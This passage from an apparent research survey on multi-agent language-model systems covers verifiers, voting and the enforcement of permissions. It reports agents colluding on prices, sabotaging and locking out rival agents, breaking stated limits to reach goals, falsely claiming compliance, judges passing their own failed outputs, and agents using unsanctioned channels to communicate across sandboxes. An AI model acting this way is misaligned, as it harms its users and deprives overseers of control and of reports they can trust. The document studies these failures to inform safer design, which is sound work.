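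When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fully competitive sellers would also end up at the same price, near cost. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

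*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) supports the concern more directly. It found that agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller took the whole market. Standard pricing algorithms usually settle near the competitive price in such markets. The results also depended on how sellers deployed their agents, so a regulator could not predict prices from the model and prompt alone.

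### Three agents with incompatible orders

In Anthropic's last experiment, the agents could not all carry out their instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, on a machine that all of them could change. None had any information about the others at the start. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

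All the models quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. Agents interfered with their rivals' work, disguised their own and sometimes cut off the others' access to the machine. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce.** All three agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
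- **No settlement.** The conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often cleaned up the damage, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide.

Some of the runs counted in the 98% included bad behavior. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The contest ended the conflict, but two of the three users would not have got the program they asked for, and the agents had decided this among themselves.

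Much of the harm required administrator rights. An agent without them could still have overwritten the program, but it would have been far less able to lock out the others. Removing those rights protects against both the first hours of conflict and its outcome, which a better model alone did not do in this experiment.

### Mixing models and owners

Anthropic used only Claude models, and all the agents in a group ran the same one. It expects agents in the outside world to vary more because they will have different histories and come from different companies. How much this variation helps depends on the type of failure.

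Using different models seems to make a group less uniform. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) found that using different models changed a group's shared opinions much more than assigning social roles did. Roles made individual agents change their minds more often, but the agents mostly moved back and forth. A developer who wants a range of views therefore probably won't get it by giving copies of one model different roles.

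The effect also depends on which models the agents use. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups running on different model families cooperated to markedly different degrees in the same social dilemma. This makes results from mixed groups hard to interpret. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) points out that studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have not controlled for which model each agent uses, so their findings could come from particular models, from language models in general or from that specific mix of models.

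Mixing different models does not reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than markets with a single model. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Sellers that pushed prices up gained less than those that went along. GPT was more inclined than DeepSeek to raise prices, but it earned the least and DeepSeek the most. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in size alone did not prevent collusion either, though the agents did respond to a simple instruction to avoid it.

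No one has yet run the turf war with a mixed group of agents. Such a group might do worse than its best member, because one agent that resorts to force can lock out two others that would have agreed to a truce.

When agents have different owners, a single orchestrator may not be available, since somebody would have to collect every request in advance. Programming tests by Mediratta and colleagues suggest that letting one agent finish before the next begins is a cheaper option. With Opus 4.8, this raised success on colliding requests from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. Across the six set-ups with other models, running agents in turn matched the single agent's average success rate of 60%.

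Giving the second agent the first one's edit history raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of handoffs, because agents often took the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request and replaced them. The second agent probably needs the first programmer's request more than a record of the edits, although the researchers did not test that separately.

Taking turns becomes impractical with hundreds of programmers. A team could queue only the requests that affect the same files, but it is often hard to predict which files a request will affect.

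## Adding checkers and repeated attempts

Most of the agents described so far divide a job between them, but extra agents can also check or repeat the same work. A verifier inspects finished work and either accepts it or sends it back with criticism. This helps most when a result is easier to check than to produce. Alternatively, several agents attempt the same step, and the system takes a vote or picks one of the results. This helps when errors are mostly random, so another try would probably go differently.

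### Why a verifier needs little history

Most handoffs lose information, but a verifier doesn't need much of what is lost. Anthropic recommends giving the verifier the finished work, clear success criteria and the tools to run tests. A verifier that tests a program doesn't need the programmer's reasons for choosing an algorithm. In a support system, a verifier can catch a feature listed under the wrong pricing tier by comparing the drafted reply with the product documentation.

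The criteria have to be complete, though. If the customer refused a refund earlier in the conversation and nobody wrote that into the criteria, the verifier will pass a reply that offers one.

### One check and one retry

Suppose a first attempt fails with probability $e$. The verifier catches a share $q$ of the failures, and each one it catches leads to a single retry, which fails with probability $r$. Anchan and Sen give the failure rate after the check as

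$$e(1-q) + q\,e\,r.$$

The first term covers failures that the verifier misses, and the second covers failures that it catches but the retry does not fix. If $e$ is 10%, $q$ is 80% and $r$ is 10%, the failure rate is 2% + 0.8% = 2.8%. Over 20 such steps, the chance that every step succeeds rises from 12% to 57%. But tasks that fail once are usually harder than average, so a retry is likely to fail more often than a first attempt. If $r$ is 50% instead, the failure rate is 6%.

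*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured these quantities on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once, and different models then reviewed the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised its answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
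|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% | 668 |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% | 1,353 |

With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, $e$ was 0.48, $q$ was 0.56 and $r$ was 0.56. The formula gives a failure rate of 36%, which matches the result. For the same-model reviewer, it gives 39%, but the actual rate was 42%. The formula assumes that a check never makes a correct answer wrong, but here three correct answers became wrong after a mistaken rejection. Gemini ignored the other 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. If all 18 answers had become wrong, accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no reviewer.

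So a reviewer that catches more errors is not necessarily better. But the test was small, and the gap between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. Reviewing with gpt-oss-20b also used about as many tokens as five plain attempts, and Tanveer did not test whether a vote among five attempts would have done as well.

### Verifiers that approve too soon

According to Anthropic, the most serious failure of verifiers is approving work too early. The verifier runs one or two tests, they pass, and it declares the work finished. Anthropic also warns that a verifier whose only instruction is to check whether the output is good will approve almost anything. It suggests these remedies:

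- Give a specific instruction, such as to run the full test suite and report every failure.
- Require several scenarios, including unusual ones.
- Include inputs that should fail, such as a wrong password, and confirm that they do.
- State that the verifier must finish all the tests before it approves anything.

Anthropic does not measure how much these remedies help. They are also only instructions, and the verifier may not follow them. If a test suite exists, it is safer for ordinary code to run it and give the verifier the results.

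Anthropic encountered this problem in a project that built whole applications with a planner, a programming agent and an evaluator. The evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. In early runs, it found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The developer had to read its logs for bad judgments and rewrite its prompt several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

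The system built a game maker whose games a person could play, while in a single agent's version the characters did not respond to the controls. But the system cost more than 20 times as much, and much of the improvement may have come from the planner. The evaluator also became less useful as models improved. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary overhead on tasks the model could already do reliably, though it still helped with the hardest parts.

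The loop also needs a limit, because an agent may be unable to fix what the verifier rejects. After a few rounds, the system can pass the case to a person or return the best attempt with a warning.

### Whether a fresh context catches more

Having an agent review its own work in the same conversation is simpler than starting a separate verifier, but models judge their own recent actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same kinds of actions in the original conversation and in a fresh context. In a test on code fixes, a model with a fresh context rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to between 89% and 92% when the model rated its own fix in the conversation where it had written it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when they had written it themselves after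 reading malicious instructions hidden in a file.

The leniency came from the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A developer can therefore avoid much of the leniency by moving the work into a new context, even if the same model reviews it.

A fresh context helps less when the task is to find mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the rate of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own output. But planted errors exaggerate the benefit of a fresh context. When Tsui used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the errors were presented as someone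 else's. A fresh context makes a model less lenient, but the model still lacks the knowledge it needs to recognize some errors.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared four kinds of review by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
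| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The fresh session clearly did better than a second review in the same session, but it had no reliable advantage over a single self-review. Song excluded one self-review run because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made that last difference statistically significant. Every method missed more than 70% of the errors, which matters more to a developer than the differences between the methods.

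### Whether models favor their own work

Even with a fresh context, a model may be biased toward its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges, using criteria that a program could check, such as a ban on commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs as those of other models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On instruction-following, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

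This may not be favoritism, since a programming agent that overlooks empty lists when it writes code will probably overlook them again when it reviews the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's is often right. In Tanveer's test, the same-model reviewer was too harsh on correct answers. Whatever the cause, a capable reviewer from a different model family seems better because it is less likely to repeat the original mistake.

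### Why more votes do not remove shared errors

If several attempts at a step fail independently, a majority vote quickly removes most errors. With an odd number $N$ of attempts, each failing with probability $e$, the vote fails when more than half of them do:

$$P_{\text{vote}} = \sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j} e^j (1-e)^{N-j}.$$

Copies of a model often make the same mistakes, however. Anchan and Sen work through an example of a step with a 5.5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If one attempt fails, the chance that another fails rises from 5.5% to 17%. In their simplest version, called a common shock, all the attempts share the same outcome 12% of the time and are independent otherwise.

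| Attempts | Vote fails, independent attempts | Vote fails, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.001% | 0.7% |

Under a common shock, the failure rate never falls below 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%. The same correlation can produce a different floor if failures are shared in another way. In the worst case the model allows, each attempt fails slightly more than half the time on about 3.1% of cases and about 4% of the time on the rest. With enough votes, the majority is wrong on all of these harder cases, so the floor is 3.1%.

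The calculation treats all wrong answers as the same answer. If they differ, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Voting also requires answers that can match. Two good programs may not share a single line, so the system has to choose one by testing or judging them, and mistakes in that choice put another lower limit on the error rate.

### Several attempts or longer thinking

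The same tokens could instead let one agent think for longer, which also has diminishing returns. Anchan and Sen give an illustrative model that fails 16.1% of the time on a single attempt, 9.1% with three times the thinking, and 8.0% with unlimited thinking. A vote does better or worse than longer thinking depending on how correlated the attempts are.

| Correlation | Three attempts and a vote | Very many attempts |
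|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| *One agent with the same budget* | *9.1%* | *8.0%* |

With a large budget, the two methods perform equally well at a correlation of 0.497. For the step with the 5.5% failure rate, voting does better with a large enough budget if unlimited thinking would still leave more than 3.1% of attempts wrong. A developer can estimate how well each method would do by running the same cases several times, then once with a much larger thinking budget.

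These numbers are invented, and real results depend on the token budget. In Tran and Kiela's tests, a single agent clearly beat an ensemble at 1,000 thinking tokens, but its lead had almost disappeared at 10,000. This is only a rough test of voting, because a judge rather than a vote decided the ensemble's answer.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

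The researchers gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each agent received the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and the required lead is $k$, the chance of settling on the right one is at least

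$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p$ = 99.9% and $k$ = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, success would be practically impossible. If $p$ were 99%, voting with a lead of three would solve the puzzle only 34% of the time, but a lead of four would raise this to 99%. The required lead therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task.

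The system made no errors. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came with confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

Voting alone would not have been enough. Anchan and Sen calculate that, for a run of a million handoffs to succeed, each handoff can add a chance of failure of about one in a million at most. At the 0.02 assumed in their ledger example, almost every run would fail within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by passing on the complete position instead of a summary.

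### Why few real tasks work this way

A short computer program can solve the same puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the run tested only whether agents could carry it out. The method also needs steps that somebody can define in advance, a complete state that fits in a short message, and answers that match exactly. Repairing software usually meets none of these conditions. The ledger task described earlier comes closer to meeting them.

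A system can fail even on a suitable task if the model usually gets a single step wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. They again supplied the strategy and used one agent per move with voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 143 moves, 16% with 168 moves, and none with 195 moves.

The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, so additional votes only confirmed the wrong answer. In Towers of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on any measured move. Pushkin and Abbé got 76% on the 195-move puzzle by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagreed. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, so a vote among different models might help, though they did not test this.

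### What debate adds to a vote

In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually with a vote at the end. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote by comparing nine versions of debate with a vote among five agents that had no discussion, on seven sets of questions.

| Model | One agent | Vote only | Best debate |
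|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

They explain this result with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Suppose an agent's belief amounts to six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of five peers with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which brings the totals to nine and six, still 60% for the right answer. A single debate may make the agents more or less accurate, but on average discussion does not make them more likely to be right.

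Debate can cancel the benefit of having several agents. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without improving their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments behind them. A model that can recognize a good argument may do better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that debate can raise agents' average belief in the right answer if they report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. It also finds that more varied starting answers help, because the right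 one is more likely to be among them.

The benefit of debate also depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate added little to a vote with Qwen2.5-3B but produced a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. The gains were larger when the correct answer more often appeared among the agents' first answers but lost the vote. Choi and colleagues tested only small, older models in their main comparison, so debate may work better with current ones. A fair test should give the vote as many answers as the debate. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15 answers, so the vote should also use 15 rather than five.

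## Whether agents keep to the limits they are told

Checks and votes can catch a wrong answer, but an agent can also reach the right answer by doing something it had no permission to do. A support agent might open another customer's file to diagnose a fault, and its reply would not show this. If the rule against opening other files exists only as text in the prompt, it is an instructed limit. An enforced limit is imposed by software outside the model and holds whatever the model chooses. Several studies from late 2026 tested instructed limits on agents that had the means to exceed them. The share of runs in which agents crossed the limit ranged from none to all, depending on the model, the task and the prompt.

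### How such a test works

Most of these tests have four parts:

1. The agent gets a task and the tools to carry it out.
2. A boundary rules out some of what those tools can do. The prompt may state it, or it may follow from what the user asked for.
3. Crossing the boundary would make the task easier, or is the only way to finish it. No software prevents this.
4. A program or another model reads the whole record of actions and decides whether any of them crossed the boundary.

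The whole record of an agent's actions matters because the agent can break a limit and still fail at its task, or break one without its answer showing it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security test at a helpdesk. The agent has an ordinary account and has to find out whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket, but it may not change who owns it. An internal function of the site would let it change the owner and then read the code. An agent that keeps to the limit tries to open the ticket, fails, and reports that it could not get the code.

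### When the limit blocks the only way to finish

All 30 *ScopeBench* tasks work like this, so an agent can finish only by crossing the stated limit. Eight models attempted each task three times without a limit and six times with one. Any run under a limit that hands in the code must have crossed the line. For the other runs, a judge model read the record. If $m$ is the share of runs that hand in the code and $q$ is the share of the rest that the judge flags, the violation rate is

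$$m + (1-m)\,q.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, $m$ was 32.2% and $q$ was 49.2%, which gives 65.6%, the highest rate of the eight. The lowest was 13.3%. The judge somewhat overcounted violations. A human expert who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 runs and found no missed violations, but agreed with only 36 of the 50 the judge had flagged. Correcting for this lowers the range to between 4% and 62%.

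In 46 runs, the agent got the code by breaking a limit it had been told to keep, but did not submit it, sometimes because it recognized the mistake and looked for a permitted route instead. A test that graded only the result would count these runs as compliant.

The written limit did restrain the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the tasks when given no limit and 9.4% when given one, though it broke the limit in 30% of the runs that had one. Most real tasks can be finished in a permitted way, so these rates describe agents under unusually strong pressure to break the limit.

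### When a permitted way is open

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases of agents doing more than a user had asked. In a typical case, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. Each task has a list of actions that fall outside the request. The agent never sees the list, but it can complete the task without taking any of those actions, and it can ask a simulated user questions.

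Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, ran every task in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped their limits in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an inconvenient procedure (23.5%), than when the task included malicious text from a third party (17.6%).

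Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They ran 13 models on their Authorization Drift Benchmark, which has 648 samples from seven fields, for a total of 25,207 runs. "Drift" means that an agent takes in more data, uses more tools, affects more people or keeps working for longer than the task allows, without anyone telling it to. In one task, a user wants a poll to find a meeting time. After a tool result marked calendar invitations as "recommended", some agents also sent them to everyone who had voted.

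The most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need. They could usually have completed the task without drifting. Eight of the models together attempted each task up to 32 times, and at least one attempt did so on 86% of tasks. On the average task, though, only about a third of attempts did.

These drift rates are weak evidence of how often agents drift in everyday use, because the researchers selected tasks that tempted agents to drift. A task passed the automatic screening only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. The limits are also mostly unwritten professional norms, and some users would have welcomed the calendar invitations. When a person checked 20 of the samples, only 14 had a fully workable, permitted way to do the task.

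| | ScopeBench | AuthorizationBench | Authorization Drift Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Website security tests | Ten personal and professional fields | Seven fields, mostly technical |
| Limit | Stated in the prompt | Implied by the request | Mostly professional norms |
| Permitted way to finish | None | Always open | Intended for every task |
| Runs over the limit | 13% to 66%, by model | 10.5% to 26.6%, by set-up | 3% to 61%, by model |

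### Whether capable models overstep more

Cao and colleagues found that more capable models drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 between task success and drift across their 13 models. But Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, and Caldwell and colleagues concluded that the two do not rise and fall together.

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each group tested. Cao and colleagues included weak ones, such as a Llama 4 model that completed 27% of tasks and drifted in 3% of runs. A model that makes little progress on its tasks has few chances to overstep. The six strongest models they tested completed 90% to 93% of tasks but drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Zhang and colleagues tested no weak models, and three of their four completed about 95% of tasks.

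The *ScopeBench* scores fit the same explanation. Across the eight models, the correlation between capability and violations is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.2 without the two weakest. So a model needs some capability before it can overstep its limits, but beyond that point capability only weakly predicts how often it does.

The way Cao and colleagues selected their tasks may also have strengthened the link they found. They screened the tasks with two models, and one of these, Qwen3.6-35B, had the highest drift rate of the 13 models, so the tasks may expose its particular weaknesses.

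More reasoning did not help either. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

### Limits that nobody made clear

Agents sometimes overstep because they cannot tell where the limit is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose, and the agent tried to delete another person's files as well.

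The three agents proposed 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 of which broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agents had read. At most 3% of requests led to such an action when the request named its target directly, compared with 34% to 63% when the agent had to work out the targets from a range of ticket numbers.

The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, naming the environment, the owner and the component that the agent was allowed to touch. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an action out of bounds. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, and a real user may not foresee which restriction will matter. The agents could also finish the job without breaking the rule.

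### Limits that the agent forgot

Models can become less likely to follow an instruction as the context grows, as the earlier test with arithmetic problems showed. But forgetting does not explain most of the violations in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 downloadable models in simulated organizations. In each of its 97 scenarios, the user's goal conflicts with a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The correct response is to do what the rule allows, then stop and report.

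In one version of each scenario, the rule was in an internal document that the task referred to. When agents told to keep going broke these rules, 98.3% of the violations came after the agent had been shown the rule. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. These runs typically took about 40 tool calls, so forgetting may still be a bigger factor in much longer runs.

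An agent can also remember a limit and decide it no longer applies. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes security testers who worked alongside language models. In one session, a model suggested testing a network outside the agreed scope, and the tester picked that suggestion from a list. The model later recognized that the network was out of scope but continued because the tester had chosen it.

### Limits traded against the goal

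The remaining cause is that the agent weighs the limit against the goal and chooses the goal. This is probably the most common cause when a rule gets in the way of the task. In 83% of the violations that Lee and colleagues examined in detail, the agent cited the user's goal to justify breaking the rule.

Agents seldom break the rule at first. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) gives agents tasks they can't complete without breaking a rule. In one example, flights are banned but only a flight can meet the trip's deadline, so the right answer is to refuse. In a similar case in *Agentic Pressure* (2026), the agent searched for trains several times and confirmed that none would arrive in time. It then called the ban a strict policy that "leads to failure" and decided to book a flight "as an exception".

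Whether an agent takes a forbidden action can depend on how the prompt presents that action. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, ran pairs of agents on a shared system for releasing software. Each agent's written assignment covered its own release, but its tools could also cancel the other agent's jobs. The table shows how many of 52 runs included such interference when the agents were competing for a reward.

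| How the prompt presented the action | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed among the options | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, with its effect on the reward | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout. A developer who generates a menu of actions for an agent should therefore leave out any actions that belong to another agent, even if the first agent's assignment already rules them out.

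The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs, though only some of those runs offered the strongest temptation. When they declined, they cited harm or fairness to the other agent about 88% of the time and the fact that the job belonged to someone else about 28% of the time. A model that declines mainly because of harm or fairness might still cross a boundary when doing so seems harmless. AuthorizationBench gives weak support for this concern. Agents overstepped in 20.8% of runs when the action did no direct harm and 17.9% when it did, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

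### What wording and placement change

Clearer wording works when the limit was unclear, as the scope statements showed. More formal wording does not seem to. Caldwell and colleagues wrote each limit once as a casual message and once as a formal brief with numbered rules, and the overall violation rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. (Opus 4.8 did cross the line 11 points more often with the casual version, but 30 tasks are too few to settle the effect on one model.)

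The placement of a rule made a much larger difference. Lee and colleagues put the same rule in either the user's request or an internal document, and ran every task with and without pressure to finish.

| Where the rule was | Violations, no added pressure | Violations, told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

This suggests repeating every important limit in a scoped agent's assignment, even if a project file already contains it. The result may not hold for the best proprietary models, which the study left out.

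Many developers tell agents not to stop until the job is done, and the right-hand column also shows the effect of this instruction. In this test, the software also sent an automatic message whenever the agent stopped early, asking it to reread the request and continue. Half of the extra violations came before any such message, so the opening instruction was enough to cause those violations. A safer prompt would tell the agent that stopping at a limit and reporting it counts as finishing, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

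An orchestrator shouldn't rely on an agent's own report of what it did. In the sample of violations that Lee and colleagues reviewed, Gemma 4 26B told the user it had followed the rules in 12 of 20 cases. Models that broke more rules tended to disclose fewer of their violations.

### Reminders, questions and separate planners

Researchers have tested reminders of the limit much less than reminders of the task. In *Beyond Automation*, a tester's explicit ban stopped the actions the model had proposed, but such interventions did not reliably keep models within scope for the rest of the work.

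Asking the user looks more promising. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This may only mean that cautious agents both ask more and overstep less. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and a violation, the agent asked nothing until after its first violation.

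Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor reduced drift, mainly because the agent did less work. When Cao and colleagues tested the split with Qwen3.6-35B, drift fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but task success fell from 93% to 24%. The share of runs that succeeded without drifting also fell, from 37% to about 21%, so the split left users worse off.

### What training might change

None of these studies trained a model to keep to limits, although Caldwell and colleagues propose their benchmark as a target for such training. The main evidence on whether it would help is that models differ widely in how well they keep to limits. In Kanchi's study, newer Claude models stayed within limits in a situation where Sonnet 4.5 did not, but the comparison can't show whether training on limits caused the difference.

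A model that keeps to one kind of limit can overstep another. GLM 5.3 broke only 1% of the document rules in *Unfinished-Bench* when told to keep going, the lowest rate of the 12 models, while gpt-oss-120b broke 90%. Yet in AuthorizationBench, GLM 5.3 overstepped more than any of the other three models. It had a written rule to follow in the first test but had to infer what the user had not authorized in the second. A developer choosing a model for a restricted role should therefore test it on the kind of limit the role will have.

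## Enforcing limits outside the model, and what they leave open

Because agents sometimes break written limits, a developer who needs a limit to hold has to enforce it in software. The usual guide is least privilege, an old computer security principle that every user, program or agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders needs permission to read them but not to change them.

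Most agents have more access than their tasks require. Kanchi notes that no organization rewrites its access rules for every job ticket, so permissions tend to match an agent's general role rather than its current task. Developers can reduce this excess access with several layers of enforcement.

### Tools, arguments, credentials, sandboxes and approval

A tool allowlist is the easiest layer to add. The software refuses any call to a tool that isn't on the list, and the only drawback is that the agent can't do work that needs the missing tools. The usual mistake is to remove one tool and leave another that can do the same thing. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined three programming agents in different modes to see which of 599 sensitive outcomes they could bring about, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts direct file editing,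 but it keeps the command line and can start other agents that edit files. It could bring about the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the command line, and it could bring about only 76.

A list of forbidden tools is riskier than a list of permitted ones, because it allows any tool that somebody adds later. In Claude Code, a subagent forbidden only Write and Edit still has every tool from connected outside services.

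The next layer checks the values inside a call. Claude Code can run a script, called a hook, before each tool call. In Anthropic's example, an agent may only read a database, so the hook searches every command for words such as INSERT and DELETE and blocks any command that contains one. This works poorly on free text. The script would block a harmless search for the word "update" but allow a command that deletes a file with `rm`. An order number or a sum of money is much easier to check.

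Hooks take work to write and maintain, and they can fail without stopping the agent. On macOS and Linux, a hook script that lacks permission to run blocks nothing. If the agent's definition is in a project folder the user has not marked as trusted, the agent runs without its hooks. Anthropic suggests testing the block by asking the agent to attempt a forbidden update.

If each agent has its own credential, a key or token that identifies a program to a service, the service can check whether that agent is allowed to make a request. The payment system can then reject a refund request from the search agent, even if that agent has found a way around its tool list. This requires issuing, renewing and cancelling many credentials. If all the agents share one powerful account, the service cannot tell which agent sent a request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists stolen tokens and subagents with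 more authority than their task requires among the main threats to multi-agent systems.

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and restricted network access. It limits what a command can affect, however the command is worded, so it suits agents that run code. But it also blocks tasks that need outside resources, such as downloading a software package, so developers allow exceptions. Each exception is a possible way out of the sandbox. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox permits email, so a manipulated agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

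Sandboxes can also fail to isolate agents, as two cases from 2026 show. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in September, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned channel to communicate (summarized in Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Developers should therefore test the isolation from inside the sandbox by trying to reach the internet and the other agents.

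The last layer is human approval, which can handle cases that no rule covers. But it takes people's time, and someone who has to confirm many harmless actions will probably start approving them without reading them. Approval also does nothing if the agent can reach the same result by a route that doesn't require it.

Chen and colleagues measure the effect of approval by counting how many participants must act together. Let $X$ be the full list of outcomes and $X_C$ the outcomes possible in configuration $C$. Let $m_C(x)$ be the smallest number of participants, human or AI, that can bring about outcome $x$. Then

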